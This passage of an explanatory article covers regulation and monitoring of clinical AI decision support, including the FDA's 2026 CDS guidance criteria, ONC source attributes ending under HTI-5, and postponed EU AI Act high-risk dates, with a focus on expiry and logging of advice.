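A trigger that never fires may be broken, or the event it detects may be rare. The expected number of events helps to tell which. If the silent run suggests that a trigger should fire *n* times a month, the chance of a month with no firings is about e^(−*n*). For a trigger that should fire once a month, that chance is 37 percent, so one month without a firing is little evidence of a fault. For a trigger that should fire six times, it is 0.2 percent, and someone should investigate. For rare events, such as a newly recorded allergy to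 a particular drug, a technician can enter the event for a fictional test patient every week and confirm that the withdrawal appears.

### What the FDA regulates

The main American and European rules on AI decision support cover the software as a product and do not require individual advice to have an expiry time. Which rules apply depends largely on whether the software counts as a medical device.

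In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision support from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the agency issued on January 29, sets out how it interprets the exemption. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring devices.
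2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as individual test results and practice guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Time-critical software fails Criterion 4 because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis and software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. A tool that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours is also a device the FDA intends to oversee. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for a similar tool that predicts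 future events without such a short time frame.

The January 29 version replaced one from January 6. According to the National Law Review, the earlier version had dropped most of the language saying that time-critical software also automatically failed Criterion 3, but a stray reference remained. The FDA has since deleted a reference of this kind. The correction makes little practical difference, because software that fails any one criterion is a device.

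Advice B resembles another of the FDA's examples, a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Advice A is a less clear case. A single potassium result counts as ordinary medical information, but "withhold spironolactone" names only one action, and some doctors would lower the dose instead. Software that listed both options would fit Criterion 3 better.

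The FDA bases its test on how urgently the clinician has to decide, not on how soon the advice goes out of date. A list of options for treating high potassium might be out of date by the next morning and still fall outside the agency's oversight.

The FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, tell the user when expected data are missing, and give the date or version of any guideline the software relies on. These steps would make stale advice easier to spot. In an example about lung disease, the software also shows the date of the patient's measurements. The guidance does not set a time after which a recommendation lapses, and none of its examples involves software that withdraws its own earlier advice. It also does not specify which other requirements apply to software that counts as a device, so the FDA could still ask about expiry when it reviews a particular product.

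### American transparency rules

Separate rules apply to health-record software with federal certification, which hospitals need for some Medicare programs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification. Its *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires certified software to support "source attributes", which are facts about each decision-support tool.

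There are 31 of these attributes for predictive tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They include who funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers must also apply risk management to these tools. A hospital could learn from the attributes how a sepsis model was validated, but not whether a patient's score is still valid a few hours later.

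ONC's new rule, HTI-5, will soon end both requirements. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November 2026 report to Congress. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave several reasons for the removal, including that clinicians rarely opened this information during care. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the people who use the information are on hospital safety and purchasing committees.

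The commenters have a good point about expiry rules. A nurse needs to see the time limit beside the advice, but a committee choosing that limit needs to know which data the model uses and when the vendor changes the model. From December 28, a hospital will have to ask for this information in its contract. It could also ask for the time of every input, a log of withdrawals, and notice before each model update so it can repeat the replay before the new version goes live.

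Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often people reverse an AI system's output, and cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The percentages alone don't show whether the AI was wrong from the start or the clinicians had newer information. To distinguish the two, a hospital has to log the facts available at each decision, with their times.

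### The EU's AI Act

In the European Union, AI medical devices must meet both the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the existing medical device rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, lawmakers kept both sets of requirements, although some industry groups wanted only the medical device rules to apply.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet because amendments now in force postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the European Parliament's summary give the same new dates.

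| Type of high-risk system | Previous date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety laws, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, human oversight, automatic logging and monitoring after sale. The instructions for use must state the system's expected lifetime, but none of these duties sets an expiry time for individual advice, and none of the eight changes that Orrick lists would add one. The logs could still help a hospital that sets its own time limits, if they show when the system gave each piece of advice and which data it used.
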